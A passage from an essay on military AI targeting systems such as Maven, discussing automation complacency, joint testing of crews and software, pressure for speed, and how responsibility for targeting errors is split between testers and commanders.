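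Pfaff repeats an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop checking it, and that systems more prone to failure are typically safer. That is possible, but "typically" seems too strong. If a system makes 10 errors in every 1,000 cases and its crew catches one of them, nine get through. If a less reliable system makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and its crew catches 80, 20 get through. The crew would have to catch more than 91 of those 100 errors for the less reliable system to be safer.

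Only a test of the crew and software together can show how many errors people catch, which is a good argument for Pfaff's general approach. The same approach might have exposed the weakness behind the Minab strike. An exercise with a few deliberately outdated records might well have revealed that the analyst's 2019 note never reached the target database, and that some staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence. Testing Maven alone would not have revealed either problem.

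### Pressure for speed and the role of testers

Leaders who understand AI well may still have to move faster than they would like. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) oversees responsible AI but is also in charge of speeding up AI adoption, and it lists "speed" first when it describes its approach. Success stories add to the pressure. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* reports that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003.

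Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, makes a similar comparison in AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future*. He said the Army's artillery school teaches that one fire support cell can handle 13 or 14 targets a day, whereas American forces struck more than 1,000 a day in the Iran campaign. This compares one cell with a whole campaign, and the campaign's 13,000 targets in 38 days average only about 340 a day. Still, a commander whose superiors expect such numbers will find it hard to ask for another day of checks.

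If senior commanders did bypass warnings about old intelligence on Iran, as CNN's sources alleged, more education would probably not have stopped them, but a rule with consequences might have. For example, the targeting software could hold back any target with an old record until a named officer signed for it.

It may also be unrealistic to expect much technical expertise from commanders, who change posts every few years and rely on many systems. Independent testers can specialise. They can find out that version 7 of a recogniser mistakes buses for launchers in fog, and the commander then only has to read the summary. But the testers won't know that tonight's mission has moved to a snowy valley, or that the enemy has just started using a new kind of netting. The commander's staff may know both, so someone on the staff has to realise that these changes could affect the recogniser's accuracy.

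Dividing the expertise also makes it harder to decide who is to blame for a mistake. Pfaff warns that if commanders must answer for everything they should have known, they may avoid systems they can't fully understand. With a looser standard, they could blame the machine for their own failures. A signed test summary would make responsibility clearer, because the testers would answer for its figures and the commander for using the recogniser in conditions the summary listed as untested.
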